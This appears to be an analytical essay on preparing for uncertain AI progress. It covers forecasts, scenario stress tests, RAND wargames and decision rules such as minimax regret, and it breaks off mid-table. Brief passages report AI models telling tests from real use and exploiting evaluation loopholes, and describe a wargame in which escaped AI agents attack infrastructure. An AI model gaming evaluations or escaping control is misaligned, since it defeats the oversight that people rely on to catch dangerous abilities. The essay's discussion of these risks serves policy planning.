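In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, was 2030. Some news reports nevertheless presented the authors' newer forecasts as a retreat from 2027, including a *Guardian* article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors. The authors' medians did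 move later during 2025, but FutureSearch (2026) shows that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's moved earlier again at the start of 2026.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is a system so capable that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the latest forecasts, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with this system would rather replace its whole human research staff with AI than have the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher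 a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted this change. If METR's central estimates are right, AI's effect on research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The forecast is therefore as uncertain as that assessment, in which METR found a much smaller acceleration when it included other companies' models. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main result.

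Writing one precise scenario lets forecasters measure progress against it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario moves from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the move would fall about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated the pace at 70 to 90% by August 2026. It also recorded clear misses, such as the prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026.

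This kind of scenario gives an organisation a timetable to watch, but no guidance on what to do if AI stalls or improves slowly. Its detail also makes it persuasive in the way Tversky and Kahneman described. A planner could use it as the explosion case in a larger set and give a separate probability to an intelligence explosion in general.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Forecasters can measure the accuracy of probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a set of scenarios, it is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the result, which is 1 for the scenario that happens and 0 for the others. The economists' probabilities would score as follows:

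| Scenario that happens | Economists | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Moderate | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Rapid | 1.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these rows will apply, and not until the end of 2030. One result is weak evidence of whether 14% was reasonable, because events with a 14% chance do happen. Forecasts with earlier deadlines provide more evidence.

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low.

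Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and AI nearly reached it before the survey closed. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May.

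Superforecasters had predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3, so METR's figure was already within the range of the three medians with more than seven months of the year left. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above METR's figure, which would take about ten months at the OECD's seven-month doubling time, so even 2028 looks late.

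This record is a reason to raise low probabilities for the fast cases, including the 12.6% that superforecasters gave the rapid scenario in the Karger survey, but it isn't enough to determine by how much. These forecasts concern test scores over a short period, and one unexpected burst of progress could explain several of the errors. Forecasters who now correct for those errors could overestimate progress if chips run short or investment falls.

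Another reason to treat 14% as too low for the explosion case is that the survey's definition of "rapid" includes robots that can work in any home or factory. Some respondents might have chosen "moderate" as the best match for a future in which AI surpasses people at nearly all cognitive work but robots lag behind. The survey also closed in February 2026, before METR's findings at Anthropic. An organisation that takes its probabilities from this survey should therefore also test its plan with a chance of rapid progress two or three times as high.

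## Testing a plan against every case

A stress test checks one plan against every scenario in the set to find where the plan would fail. It doesn't require probabilities, so a team can run one while its members still disagree about how fast AI will improve. Once the organisation has found the failures, probabilities can help it judge how much each one would matter.

### A two-hour workshop

GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) contains a stress test for policy teams. GO-Science is the short name of the Government Office for Science, which also wrote the British AI scenarios. The test takes about two hours and suits up to 16 people, who should know the policy but need not have helped to write the scenarios. It has four steps:

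1. The facilitator introduces the scenarios, with a one-page handout for each (20 minutes).
2. The facilitator introduces the policy and checks that everyone understands its objectives (10 minutes).
3. The participants split into groups, one for each scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has come true and decides whether the policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification (60 minutes).
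4. The facilitator records the verdicts in a table, with policies down the side and scenarios across the top, and everyone discusses the results (30 minutes).

Ten minutes is very little time for the second step. A policy's documents usually include its objectives but may leave out its assumptions about the world. If a team lists these assumptions before the workshop, each group has something specific to check.

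GO-Science tells groups not to change a scenario to make the policy work better. People who designed the policy will be tempted to do this, and GO-Science warns facilitators about defensiveness and groupthink. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends the same method and warns of confirmation bias. One remedy is to invite people from outside the team and ask them what would make the policy fail.

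Calling a policy "redundant" can obscure whether it is unnecessary or ineffective. A flood barrier could get that label because the river never rises or because the water goes over the top. GO-Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a blank results table for the same exercise, uses "will not work" instead of "redundant". Teams should use both labels so they know whether to reduce a policy's budget or redesign it.

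Policies that work in every scenario can go ahead, and those that work in none need revising. If a policy works only in some, the team can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan. GO-Science calls a single workshop "a rough and ready process" and says a complex policy may need several rounds.

### A retraining programme in four cases

Suppose a region has a million workers, half of them in offices, and plans a five-year retraining programme starting in January 2027. Each year it will offer 4,000 places on a one-year course in office work with AI tools. It will pay students a living allowance and publish a monthly count of the office jobs that local employers are cutting. It aims for 70% of students to have a job within six months of finishing.

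The plan assumes that about 4,000 office workers a year will need retraining, that employers will still want the skills on the syllabus when students finish, and that tax revenue will cover the cost. It runs until the end of 2031, a year longer than the British scenarios, so a team using those scenarios would have to extend them.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how many people might need help. It models the economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. These scenarios differ in how much cognitive work AI automates, so they do not match the four cases exactly.

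The course works best if AI plateaus, because the tools students learn to use stay much the same for years. The number of students is harder to predict, since it depends on how many firms reorganise around existing AI. If the change is modest, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 people in this region, and most of the course's places could stay empty. But the models of late 2026 could already replace a lot of office work, so job losses might be much higher even if AI never improved again.

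**Slow case.** The syllabus needs regular updates, though less often as time passes. A more serious problem is that students finish the course as beginners. In the British Slow Burn scenario, job losses fall mainly on junior staff and people with routine tasks, so a 45-year-old payroll clerk who retrains may be applying for the kind of post that employers are cutting. The programme could add paid work placements so that students finish with some experience.

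**Exponential case.** If the team writes the syllabus six months before the course starts, it will be 18 months old when the students finish. At the OECD's doubling time of seven months, the tasks AI can complete become almost six times as long in that period. Work that AI could not do when the team planned the course may be routine for it by graduation. If the team instead divides the course into three-month units and plans each one three months ahead, each plan will be six months old when its unit ends, and the tasks AI can complete will have become less than twice as long.

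Job losses may also come all at once. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 4% by 2030, or 20,000 jobs in this region. The programme would have offered 16,000 places by then, nearly enough if the losses are evenly spread. But AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If 18,000 people lost their jobs in one year, the last of them would wait more than four years for a place.

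**Explosion case.** Under extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That is close to 100,000 people in this region, and the programme would need 25 years to train them all. An intelligence explosion may be even more severe. In that case, a course in office skills would prepare students for jobs that hardly exist, though the living allowance would still help them.

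Funding could fail too. Wenger (2026) points out in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that taxes on labour bring in two-thirds of US federal revenue. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Total wages would still recover once the economy had grown by a third, which takes about two years at the scenario's 15% annual growth. The danger is greatest before that growth happens, or in a region whose employers close while the profits go elsewhere.

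The table gives one plausible set of verdicts:

| Part of the programme | Plateau | Slow | Exponential | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 places a year | Modify: fewer places if firms change little | Robust | Modify: prepare for a sudden rush | Will not work |
| One-year office course | Robust | Modify: add paid placements | Modify: split into three-month units | Will not work |
| Living allowance | Robust | Robust | Robust | Modify: pay it without requiring a course |
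| Monthly count of job cuts | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust |

Only the monthly count works in every scenario without changes. It is a no-regret move, an action worth taking whichever scenario occurs, and it costs little. The team could also draft rules now for paying the allowance without requiring a course, but use them only if mass unemployment occurred.

The team has to test the amended plan again, because a change that helps in one case can do harm in another. Three-month units suit the exponential case, but in a plateau employers might prefer a year-long qualification that stays useful for a decade. Paid placements help in three cases but are pointless in the explosion case if firms no longer need the workers. Several plans may survive after a few rounds of testing, so the team needs a rule for choosing among them.

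Google DeepMind's economists have applied the same idea to a wider range of policies. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven economic policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, with durability across scenarios as one criterion. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies at levels of disruption ranging from mild shocks to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It favours a negative income tax, in which the state tops up low incomes and gradually withdraws the money as people earn more.

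A negative income tax should do better in a stress test than a retraining course, because payments rise automatically when people lose work, whichever jobs disappear. But it doesn't help a clerk find a new job, and the government still has to fund it. The researchers used an automated evaluation with multiple agents instead of a workshop. That makes it practical to test 24 policies, but officials would need to check the results with people who have run such schemes.

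### Why the British scenarios leave out the government

The British scenarios leave out new UK policies so that officials can test those policies against each scenario. The Government Office for Science also wanted departments to share a baseline, and a scenario containing one department's policies would be less useful to the others.

Leaving out government responses makes the scenarios less realistic. If unemployment rose to recession levels, as it does in Transformation Economy, ministers would almost certainly respond. A retraining team that takes the scenario literally tests its programme in a country with no emergency budget, wage subsidies or tax changes. The team may conclude that its programme has to solve the whole problem, or miss a clash with another policy. For example, a wage subsidy that keeps clerks in their old jobs for two years would leave the programme short of students.

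Other governments can act in the scenarios, as the American and Chinese governments do in Take-Off, which makes Britain look more passive than it would be. A reader could easily take Britain's lack of influence in Take-Off for a finding, but it results partly from how the office built the scenario.

Large policies are also hard to test because they can change the scenario itself. If Britain made firms liable for every error by an AI agent, adoption would slow, and the high adoption in Transformation Economy would no longer be consistent with British law. The rule against changing a scenario prevents teams from altering it to protect their plan, but it also prevents them from working out the effects of their own policy. A team can keep the rule for the first round, then hold a second to work out how firms, voters and other countries would react.

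The set has no scenario in which government action succeeds, so officials who want a goal to work towards need a different exercise. GO-Science recommends backcasting, in which a group describes the future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

### What the record shows about use

The Government Office for Science reports that officials across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. The foreword and introduction to the 2026 set don't name any department, policy or decision, so they show that officials used the 2023 scenarios but not whether any plan changed as a result. The health department, which kept three of the five scenarios, was working with the 2026 set.

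Such gaps are common in this kind of work. GO-Science observes that the benefits are often new ideas, exposed assumptions and bad ideas avoided, and that it is hard to prove afterwards where these came from. The public record may look the same whether a workshop led officials to drop a policy quietly or changed nothing, so demand for the scenarios is weak evidence of their value.

A stress test outside AI is slightly better documented. GO-Science ran a workshop for the Environment Agency and the environment department, Defra, using four scenarios from a report on the future of wireless networks. Participants looked for ways to make environmental monitoring more resilient, including networks of sensors that send data in real time. The Toolkit's case study gives no result.

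The office published a public engagement exercise with its first set of AI scenarios. Members of the public can say how they would feel about living in a particular future, which a policy team cannot answer for them. For example, a retraining team might assume that unemployed accountants would accept jobs in care homes, but a few conversations with accountants could show that many would not. Such conversations test an assumption behind a policy, but they do not replace a stress test of the policy.

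The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the OECD's four cases to inform governments about the range of progress they may face by 2030. It makes no policy recommendations, so it has no plan to test against the cases. Its use of them also does not independently confirm the OECD's work, because Bengio was one of the specialists Hobbs and colleagues interviewed.

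### Acting inside a scenario

Players in a game learn about events as they happen and have to act without knowing what comes next, whereas everyone in a written stress test can read the whole scenario before deciding whether the policy works. RAND, where Herman Kahn developed his scenarios, runs a series of such games called Infinite Potential. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, it had run 52 games based on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

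*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, usually with no preparation. In this scenario they play senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis, they discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and they agree on advice for the president. The crisis then takes a new turn, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

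The players in Robot Insurgency first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but they did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system that had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and seek its help at the same time.

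A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. A written scenario would probably have mentioned this at the start, and its readers could have gone straight to the best response. Because the players didn't know who was behind the attack, they realised that they most needed a fast way to trace an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

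A similar game could test the retraining programme. In the first turn, vacancies for office jobs fall by a third in two months, and officials must decide whether to open emergency training places without knowing whether AI or an ordinary recession is the cause. The table of verdicts has an answer for each case, but the game would show whether anyone has the authority and the data to act before it is clear which case applies.

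### RAND's 26 economic games

In November 2026, RAND published its largest set of results on economic disruption, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026). It combines observations from 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society, and they faced one of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" or "Business and Civil Society".

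In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Players therefore wanted new capabilities and plans for who does what in a crisis to be ready before social legitimacy, economic stability and control of the technology were threatened at the same time.

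These are the judgements of informed people under pressure, and we can learn little from them about how fast AI will displace workers. But the agreement across 26 groups is useful evidence about preparedness. If people from government and business repeatedly look for a tool and cannot find one, it probably does not exist, or too few people know about it.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) gives more specific advice for organisations outside government, based on five RAND games, interviews and earlier research. It recommends that even small firms put a named executive in charge of AI, list where they use it, and make sure that a person can override it in important decisions. Large buyers, investors and insurers could demand safety measures from developers. Employers, unions and charities could plan for job losses and invest in retraining.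 The worked example suggests a limit to retraining, since retraining for office work fails in the explosion case, where job losses are highest.

### How a game's design steers its findings

RAND's analysts wanted to learn which capabilities and playbooks players wished they had. Any group that spends two hours on a severe crisis and then considers what would have helped will list things it lacked. The notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies, so the list depends partly on their interpretation. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a government is unprepared, unless someone checks which items it already has.

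A twist between turns can also decide the result. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players first deal with a model from a developer their own government has funded, which gives them some leverage. The second turn removes that leverage by adding an equally capable competing model that anyone can download and that has few safety constraints. If players concluded that governments cannot control such models, their conclusion would reflect the designers' choice of twist, although that choice is realistic.

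Smith and colleagues set their games 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume the world was otherwise much as it is today. This lets players start quickly, but it makes institutions look slower than they might be. A year of rapid AI progress could bring better cyber defences, new laws and more experienced officials. It could also bring weaknesses the scenario leaves out.

The choice of players also matters. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. They filled 11 of 12 in one run and none in another. The runs dominated by analysts show how researchers think officials would behave, which may differ from what officials would do. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so differences between groups are hard to interpret.

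Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have begun similar exercises. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that these exercises follow a script familiar in cybersecurity for thirty years. The script treats a catastrophe as inevitable, assumes that the public will panic, and leads the media to treat the scenario as evidence of a threat. This is a good reason not to cite an exercise as a forecast, but a weaker objection to using one to find out whether officials could cope, since a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns. But if the designers assume panic, players will probably ask for ways to control the public and may never consider how people could help each other.

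Designers can check for such effects by changing one feature and running the game again. They could replace the panic with a calm public or let players write their own options. RAND sometimes asks players to work backwards from the crisis and consider how to prevent it, which makes the catastrophe seem less inevitable. A harder problem is that both scenarios in the 26 games involve severe disruption from advanced AI. The games can show which preparations a government would want in such a crisis, but not how many of them would be wasted if AI reached a plateau.

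## Choosing between preparing for a plateau and preparing for rapid progress

An organisation that prepares for rapid AI progress wastes money if AI reaches a plateau, but one that prepares for a plateau can lose far more if progress speeds up. A stress test may reveal both risks, but a team also needs a rule for choosing between plans.

Consider an invented company that processes insurance claims and needs a five-year plan. Under plan A, it signs a long contract for a system designed around today's AI tools. Under plan B, it automates one department and commits to the others in stages as AI improves. Under plan C, it rebuilds the whole business at once for AI that can do nearly all of its work. The table gives the company's profit or loss over the five years, in millions of pounds:

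| Plan | Plateau | Slow | Exponential | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: today's tools | 10 | 6 | −10 | −30 |
| B: in stages | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| C: rapid progress | −15 | −5 | 20 | 15 |

Plan A is cheap and works well in a plateau, but in the faster cases rivals offer a better service while the company is still paying for its old system. Plan B earns £4 million less than Plan A in a plateau because flexible contracts cost more. Plan C leaves the company with expensive capacity it cannot use unless AI improves quickly.

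### Expected value

A plan's expected value is the sum of its payoffs in each case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. If all four cases are equally likely, the expected values are −£6 million for A, £6 million for B and £3.75 million for C.

The company may not think the cases equally likely. Let p be the combined probability of the two faster cases, exponential and explosion, and split the probability equally within each pair. Plan A then averages 8 in the slower pair and −20 in the faster one, B averages 7 and 5, and C averages −10 and 17.5. The expected values are:

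A = 8(1 − p) − 20p = 8 − 28p

B = 7(1 − p) + 5p = 7 − 2p

C = −10(1 − p) + 17.5p = −10 + 27.5p

Plan C beats plan B when 29.5p is greater than 17, which means the faster pair of scenarios has to be more than about 58% likely. Plan A beats plan B when 26p is less than 1, which means that probability has to be below about 4%. Two directors who put the probability at 15% and 50% can therefore agree on plan B even if they still disagree about AI.

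The point at which C overtakes B also depends on the equal split of probability within each pair. If the company divides the probability differently, that point can be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

Survey results may not settle the choice either. Suppose the company takes its probabilities from the economists in the Karger survey, splits their 38.6% for slow progress equally between the plateau and slow cases, and treats their 14% for rapid progress as the chance of an explosion. If it counts their 47.4% for moderate progress as the exponential case, C earns £7.7 million and B earns £7.4 million. If it counts moderate progress as the slow case instead, C loses £4.1 million and B earns £6.5 million.

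### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what a plan yields in a case and what the best available plan would have yielded there. In the explosion case, for example, C earns 15 and A loses 30, so A's regret is 45. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

| Plan | Plateau | Slow | Exponential | Explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
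| B | 4 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 25 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The rule selects B and needs no probabilities, which helps a team that cannot agree on them. But it gives a case with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 50% chance, so the result depends heavily on which cases are included. The British government's 2026 scenarios, for example, include no plateau. If the plateau column is removed, C's largest regret falls to 13 and the rule selects C instead.

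Adding a plan that nobody should choose can also change the choice among the others. Suppose a director proposes a reckless plan D with payoffs of −40, −30, 10 and 40. Its largest regret is 50, so the rule would never select it. But D's payoff of 40 in the explosion case raises B's regret there from 15 to 40, while C's largest regret stays at 25, so the rule now selects C instead of B.

### Robust decision making

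Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for situations in which people cannot agree on probabilities. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Planners first agree on their goals, the actions open to them and the main uncertainties. They then run each plan through a computer model many times with different assumptions, and use statistics to find what the failures have in common. Finally, they amend the plan and run it again.

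Robust decision making aims for a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to water planning, where past conditions are becoming a poor guide to future supply.

The claims company could start with a standard, such as losing no more than £5 million in any case. Plan A fails in both faster cases and C fails in a plateau, while B passes in all four. The company should then look for assumptions that would make B fail. An obvious one is the cost of staging. If flexible contracts cost more than expected, B's payoff falls by the same amount in every case:

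| Extra cost of staging (£ million) | A has the highest expected value if p is below | C has the highest expected value if p is above | B's largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 15% | 47% | 18 |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 20 |

As the extra cost rises, the range of probabilities in which B is best shrinks from both ends, and it disappears at about £7.4 million. B remains the minimax regret choice until the extra cost reaches £10 million. Between those two figures, the two rules give different answers whatever the probability of the faster pair.

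Plan B also depends on its later stages being ready in time. If they come late, its payoffs in the two faster cases might fall to −5 and −20. C would then beat B at any probability above about 36%, and B's largest regret would rise to 35, well above C's. So the company should find out how quickly it could carry out the second stage before relying on being able to wait.

### No-regret moves, options and big bets

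Most plans combine several kinds of action. *Strategy under uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) distinguishes three. Big bets are large commitments that bring large gains in some scenarios and large losses in others. Options limit the losses in bad scenarios while keeping the chance of a large gain. No-regret moves include cutting costs and building skills.

Courtney and colleagues illustrate an option with a telecommunications company that was considering a $1 billion broadband cable network in the early 1990s. The network's value depended on demand for interactive television, which did not yet exist, so market research could not forecast it precisely. A trial network would cost much less and put the company in a good position to expand later. Similarly, they write, a chemical company can refit a few plants with an unproven technology, or buy the right to license it within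 a set period.

Plan A is a big bet on slow progress, although it looks cautious because it changes so little. Its payoffs range from 10 to −30, a wider spread than plan C's. The first stage of plan B is an option, and its price in a plateau is the £4 million the company gives up by not choosing plan A.

The term "no-regret" can mislead because a move can pay off in every scenario and still be a poor use of money. If staff training earns £1 million in every scenario and better security software would earn £3 million for the same outlay, choosing the training carries a regret of £2 million in every scenario. A team should therefore compare its no-regret moves with each other before approving them all.

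Courtney and colleagues also rank uncertainty in four levels: a clear enough future, a few distinct futures, a continuous range of futures, and true ambiguity, where planners cannot even list all the variables. The speed of AI progress is a continuous range that planners have divided into cases. Society after an intelligence explosion is closer to true ambiguity, so the explosion column of any payoff table is the least reliable. For true ambiguity, Courtney and colleagues suggest asking what an investor would have to believe to justify an investment. The 58% threshold for plan C is an answer to that kind of question.

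### The costs of preparing too early or too late

A single precaution that costs c and has a probability p of preventing a loss L is worth buying when pL is greater than c, or equivalently when p is greater than c/L. If the probability of rapid progress is 14%, as the economists estimate, a precaution that helps only in that scenario has to prevent a loss of more than seven times its cost.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this reasoning to government. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it well, including expert staff, secure testing and access to developers' information. They concede that most of this would be redundant if AI reached a plateau, but they think a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still be justified. By the formula above, it would have to be worth 20 times its cost when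 needed, which is plausible for a small testing institute. This reasoning gives weaker support to their claim that governments should spend almost without limit, because money spent on one precaution is not available for another.

Preparing too early with rigid rules can do lasting harm. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Such rules are hard to repeal, whereas a government can close an unused testing programme at the end of a budget year.

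Some results of preparing too late are permanent. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. Others are temporary but still serious. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not cope with the number of claims. Anthropic (2026) notes that these states took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Better systems would also be useful in an ordinary recession, so building them is close to a no-regret move.

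Long lead times can rule out waiting to see how fast AI improves. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), state reviews can stretch the building of a new American transmission line to 10 years or more, and getting approval to connect a power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years. A developer that applied in December 2026 would typically get approval between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. If it waited two years before applying, the plant could come too late to meet demand in the faster scenarios. An application costs far less than a power plant, so a developer could apply early and decide later whether to build.

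### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make these choices while the evidence is still coming in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects on society. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that may be hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

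The report itself shows the delay. It came out in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025, and estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. By 8 May, METR was measuring 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate. The report's leaders had already begun publishing updates between editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

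Faster testing would not remove the dilemma, because developers could miss a dangerous ability even when they test for it in time. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The claims company can calculate the maximum value of better evidence. If it knew the case in advance, it could pick the best plan and earn £10 million, £8 million, £20 million or £15 million, an average of £13.25 million if the cases are equally likely. Without that knowledge, plan B earns an average of £6 million. Perfect information is worth the difference, £7.25 million, and real evidence is worth less because it leaves some doubt. If waiting for the evidence would cost more than £7.25 million, the company should decide now.

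Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. That is a good reason to delay a decision that would be equally easy to make in 2028, such as the rate of a new tax, but not to delay work that takes five years.

Governments can also act to get evidence sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends more transparency and reporting from frontier developers. This would be useful in all four scenarios, because the same reports could reveal either an acceleration or a plateau. One drawback is that developers have commercial reasons to keep the information private.

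### Building resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can remain in control of it. They reject expected value as a basis for AI policy. Like the Government Office for Science, they argue that no record of similar events exists from which to calculate probabilities, so estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are also uncertain. For example, restricting AI to a few companies might reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it.

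They also reject compromise between the two main camps, because a measure that protects against superintelligence may make ordinary harms worse. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their main proposal is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of resilience policies as "no regret". One protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Another builds knowledge, for example through research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government. The third consists of direct defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

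A fourth group of policies promotes competition, partly by encouraging developers to release models that anyone can download. These policies would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. "AI as Normal Technology" advises governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that reverses its policy cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. In an intelligence explosion, these policies could therefore fail the paper's own test of robustness.

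The journalist Derek Thompson objects that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, so governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open models closely follow the best closed ones. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that these tools are free to download and became a core part of cyberdefence. They admit that the change to AI will not be smooth, that hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have done too little about it.

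Their reply is stronger on misuse than on loss of control. If criminals will have a tool within months, it makes sense to spend those months protecting hospitals. But that would not help developers regain control of a system if they had lost it. A few months might also matter much more in an intelligence explosion than they do today.

*AI is not normal technology* disputes the premise, arguing that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author still thinks the policy conclusions may be right, because strong defences matter even more if the technology is abnormal. So people can support much of the programme without sharing the forecast behind it, as a no-regret policy requires.

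### Steps that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at more than half, and say it could easily start in the next ten years. Human institutions would not speed up to match, so some preparation has to happen beforehand.

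One possible answer is that people should work only on giving superintelligent AI the right goals and leave other preparation to it. If it shares human goals, it can solve our other problems better than we can, and if it doesn't, it will take over and those problems will no longer matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. For example, a long manual search for new drugs has little point if AI will soon search much faster.

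They reply that some problems will arrive before a helpful superintelligence does. A small group might use less advanced AI to seize control of a country or a company, and would then control the more powerful systems that came later. Some solutions also take years to put in place, however capable AI becomes. Treaties need negotiation, officials need training, and political leaders usually stay in office for years.

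Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. The expected share is the same, but the guarantee is worth more to a country that values the first fifth of those resources more than the last. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the deal. This is a strong argument for negotiating early, although the winner might break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible is very hard.

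One objection to preparing for rapid progress is that the work would be wasted if progress slowed. Advocates reply that much of it costs little, and compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. For instance, governments and companies could agree now on safety measures that take effect only if tests find a specified danger. Until then, they would pay for little more than the tests.

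One of their riskier suggestions is to bring forward the start of the intelligence explosion so that it unfolds more slowly and people have longer to react at its peak. This would shorten the time for every other preparation, and nobody could undo it.

### Grouping policies by scenario

In October 2025, Anthropic sorted nine economic policy ideas by the severity of the disruption they would suit:

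| Scenario | Policy ideas |
|---|---|
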